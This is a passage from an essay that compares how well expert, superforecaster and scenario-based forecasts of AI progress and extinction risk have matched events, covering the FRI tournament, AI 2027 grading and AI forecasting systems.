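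A question can narrow the gap on average only if the two sides expect different answers. If the sceptic gives the discovery a 20% chance, and would move to 3.4% if it happened, the expected gap falls to 18.4 points, using a probability for the discovery halfway between theirs. But Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that experts and superforecasters in the tournament often agreed about short-term AI developments while disagreeing about extinction. To the extent that they agree, events before 2030 can't be expected to narrow the gap, even if both sides learn a great deal from them.

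A question can still be informative for one person. The institute gives the example of someone who puts the risk at 25% and would lower that estimate to 6.2% if a question were answered one way, or raise it to 29.7% if it were answered the other. This person sees only a 20% chance of the answer that would lower the estimate. By the institute's measure, such a question is worth about 5% as much as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

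The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. AI's near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities weren't strong cruxes for either group, so even a perfectly accurate model of when AI will automate coding would probably have changed few of their minds about the risk.

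One highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. The institute thinks this is mainly because a change of mind among trusted peers would mean that something surprising had happened, though conformity could have the same effect.

### What they still disagreed about

Both groups expected very capable AI this century, but the sceptics thought AI would take centuries more to displace people. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that a long tail of tasks would still require humans. The groups also disagreed about how often AIs would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

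The two groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived, and expected the same to happen to us once AI is much more capable. The concerned group was also more willing to trust arguments with several theoretical steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated. So after two months of trying to turn their dispute into forecasts, the groups still disagreed partly because they gave different weight to conceptual arguments.

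The final estimates, 0.12% and 20%, probably make the two groups look further apart than they were. The groups gave similar chances to a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including AI halving the population or making people's lives very bad. Many sceptics also considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of most people dying as they would to a 25% chance.

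The definition of catastrophe matters too. The study counted only human extinction, or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people or a tiny economy for at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that left billions of people alive in a rich economy wouldn't count, although it could under Carlsmith's definition. One commenter who otherwise agreed with the concerned group thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

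### Did the better forecasters see more danger?

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
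|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition maths | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results favour the experts more strongly if they count as separate evidence. If they were independent, the experts' forecasts would imply a chance of about 1 in 500 that all four would happen, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000, so the experts' probability would be 65 times as high. But all four depend on how fast language models improve. If they were as strongly correlated as possible, the chance of all four would be the chance of the least likely one, which is 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. The experts' probability would then be less than four times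 as high.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air, and the experts were again further off. These may not be the same experts who answered the AI questions, but the results suggest that the experts' success on AI came partly from expecting technology in general to move fast. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

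The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose views of long-term risk to trust, but it found almost no correlation between the two. As a group, the experts were more accurate about AI than the other group, and they also saw much more danger from it. But a comparison of two groups on four related questions is too little evidence for a conclusion about extinction.

Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat a simple rule that extended current trends, or even one that assumed nothing would change. This was partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but the evidence doesn't show that it beat the trend rule.

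More AI questions will resolve in 2030. The institute now also regularly surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Repeated questions let the institute see how people revise their forecasts as results come in, which the tournament couldn't do because its participants stopped forecasting in October 2022.

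### Who has predicted AI best?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer who joined the panel in August 2025, compares its forecasts and several others with what happened. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen.

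The worst miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand published AI researchers, the median answer was that AI would solve an open problem of the kind on the Millennium Prize list in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had solved one of the Millennium problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had put the chance of a Millennium solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who had predicted such progress. The AI critic Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy", and the results settled their disagreement.

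Todd's own panel forecasts were above average but still too low where he missed. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% in September. He attributes errors like this to two mistakes. He didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to one from 10% to 12%, when for a low score that is growing exponentially it is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

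Cotra's January forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 was a similar compromise. The long-run trend implied just under 20 hours, and she added a few hours in case the faster trend continued. By November the best models had reached roughly a working week, close to her 80th percentile of about 40 hours, so her range was more accurate than her median.

Forecasters did better in a survey about where benchmarks would stand at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasts were also fairly close for coding and computer use, and were clearly too low only for a test of hacking. Todd's forecast of 32% was for FrontierMath scores a year later, and he was more optimistic than most of the panel. The survey's respondents may have followed AI more closely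 than the panel, or they may have been luckier.

The choice of forecasts can reverse the conclusion. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the public predictions it describes as the loudest. By August it had settled five of them, and only one had come true. The misses included company leaders' claims that AI would write 90% of code, or be smarter than any human, by dates in 2025. The Ledger also scores forecasts differently from Todd. If something happens a year late, the Ledger counts the forecast as a miss, while Todd can call it slightly too optimistic.

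### How close was *AI 2027*?

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their scenario's figures for 2025 with the real ones and found that events had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. Using later data, the AI Futures Project raised this estimate to about 75% in July and to between 70% and 90% in August.

The average combines very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than in the scenario. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model got 74.5%. AI's help to programmers was also behind the scenario, mainly because the two authors had since lowered their estimate of how much it helped at the start.

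The result also depends on the method of averaging and the baseline. Averaging by category gave a pace between 58% and 66% of the scenario's, while weighting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. For time horizons, the pace was 104% when measured against a run of the group's April 2025 model that matches the scenario's speed, but only 66% against the mistaken graph that many readers had seen. Someone could therefore use reasonable methods to report either that events were nearly on schedule or that they were moving a third more slowly than in the scenario.

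It is also unclear whether forecasts should be graded on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the original scenario implies task lengths more than 110 times those in the companies' data, and Naam finds the gap growing. Part of this gap is expected because METR's tasks are tidier than real work. But if the gap keeps growing, a scenario's benchmark forecasts can prove accurate even as AI falls further short of what the scenario predicted for real work.

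A good grade for the scenario only weakly supports the model published with it. Most of the graded figures, such as revenue and benchmark scores, didn't come from the simulation of superhuman coding. The scenario also showed faster progress than its authors' median forecasts. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, coding would be fully automated in 2027, about three years before Lifland's original median. So far the scenario has arguably been more accurate than his more cautious forecast.

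### A forecast from one weekend

Kokotajlo's best-known success, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), is a year-by-year story that he wrote without a simulation, mostly over a weekend workshop. Nardo (2026) checked its claims in *Forecasting alpha is running out* and found that the technical ones mostly came true. Kokotajlo expected chatbots that would write notes to themselves before answering, then AI agents, and then teams of agents. He also expected the largest training run of 2024 to use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations and an age of AI assistants to arrive by 2026. His predictions about politics and culture mostly failed. AI propaganda grew less than he feared, and the internet didn't split into separate ideological versions.

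People who trust judgement more than models can fairly point to this forecast, which predicted the technology better than Cotra's far more elaborate forecast from the year before. But it also relied partly on numbers. Nardo attributes successes like this to taking steep trends seriously even when they sounded like science fiction, and Kokotajlo had worked through Cotra's spreadsheet with his own values.

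It is also only one forecast, and people remember it because it did well. If 50 people had written such stories, and each had a 5% chance of doing this well by luck, there would be a 92% chance that at least one would succeed. The forecast's many specific claims make luck less plausible, but not 50 times less, because several follow from one idea, that language models would keep improving.

The table sets the main records side by side.

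| Forecast | Main basis | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors, 2020 | Explicit model | Algorithms improved much faster than assumed |
| *What 2026 Looks Like*, 2021 | Trends and argument | Technology mostly right, politics mostly wrong |
| Tournament, 2022 | Judgement and discussion | AI progress too slow, climate technology too fast |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2024 | Judgement | Far too slow on mathematics |
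| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Trends, judgement and a simulation | 70% to 90% of the predicted pace |
| Todd's panel forecasts, 2025 | Trends and judgement | Two of five far too slow, the rest within his ranges |

The table has too little evidence to show that one method is better. Each result also depends on who made the forecast, when they made it and which questions they chose, and Kokotajlo contributed to two of the best results. Most of the misses happened because AI improved faster than people expected, so anyone who expected fast progress, for whatever reason, would have scored well in these years. The table gives some support to extending steep trends without softening them, although the people who tried this still had to choose which trend to extend.

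### Why a good record may not carry over

Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, warns that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions because their track records come mostly from questions that resolve within a couple of years. Sarma and colleagues add that too few AI forecasts have resolved to show whether, say, events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. For forecasts of extinction by 2100, that evidence will not arrive in time to be useful.

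Nardo argues that the future of AI now depends more on politics, the economy and culture, areas where forecasters who did well on the technology have done worse. *AI 2027*, for example, described China merging its AI companies' efforts by the middle of 2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete. Forecasters can't extend a trend line to predict how voters will react to an AI disaster or whether the United States and China will negotiate.

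One commenter on the tournament drew the opposite lesson, that superforecasters deserve more trust. The commenter reasoned that if the risk depends on a struggle between people and machines, it is partly a geopolitical question, and superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitics. This argument has some merit, and Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. But experience of elections and wars may not help much with a conflict that has no precedent.

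Many useful forecasts are also conditional, which makes them hard to score. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so if governments slow it, nobody will learn whether the dates were right. Yet Sarma and colleagues want more conditional forecasts, because a government told that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether its own decisions would change that chance.

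### Can AI forecasters do better?

AI systems may be able to answer far more of these questions than people can. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a system, built by Cassi, that breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and has several models make forecasts that another model combines. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that parity with the very best human forecasters was about six months away. In November, Scott Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI systems equalled or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions, and listed what they haven't yet been shown to do.

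One gap in AI forecasting is conditional questions, such as how a particular election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Companies already sell this service, but AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute is working on a new test. The experts Alexander consulted expect gradual improvement and think the systems are still behind the best superforecasters.

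Causal questions are harder still. Suppose a forecaster says that the economy is more likely to be weak in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. That might mean Democratic victories hurt the economy, or that a weak economy in 2026 would both help the Democrats and continue into 2027. To tell these apart, the forecaster can hold other factors fixed, such as the state of the economy before the vote. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a team of people to work through, but an AI could do it at modest expense. At least one company tries something like this, but nobody has yet studied how well it works.

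Nobody can observe what would have happened if a real election had gone the other way, so the institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times to see what the change caused. This should show how much worse AI systems are at causal questions than at ordinary ones, provided the difference is similar outside the game.

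The last gap on Alexander's list is AI progress, which he says the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, and OpenAI announced its solution in September. Some experts told him they didn't see this as a problem. One could argue in their defense that a 5% event should happen one time in twenty, and that a faster year than expected makes many forecasts fail together. Epoch's survey also shows that people sometimes forecast a year's benchmark results about right. But a shared surprise explains one bad year more easily than several in a row, because forecasters could have raised their estimates after each one.
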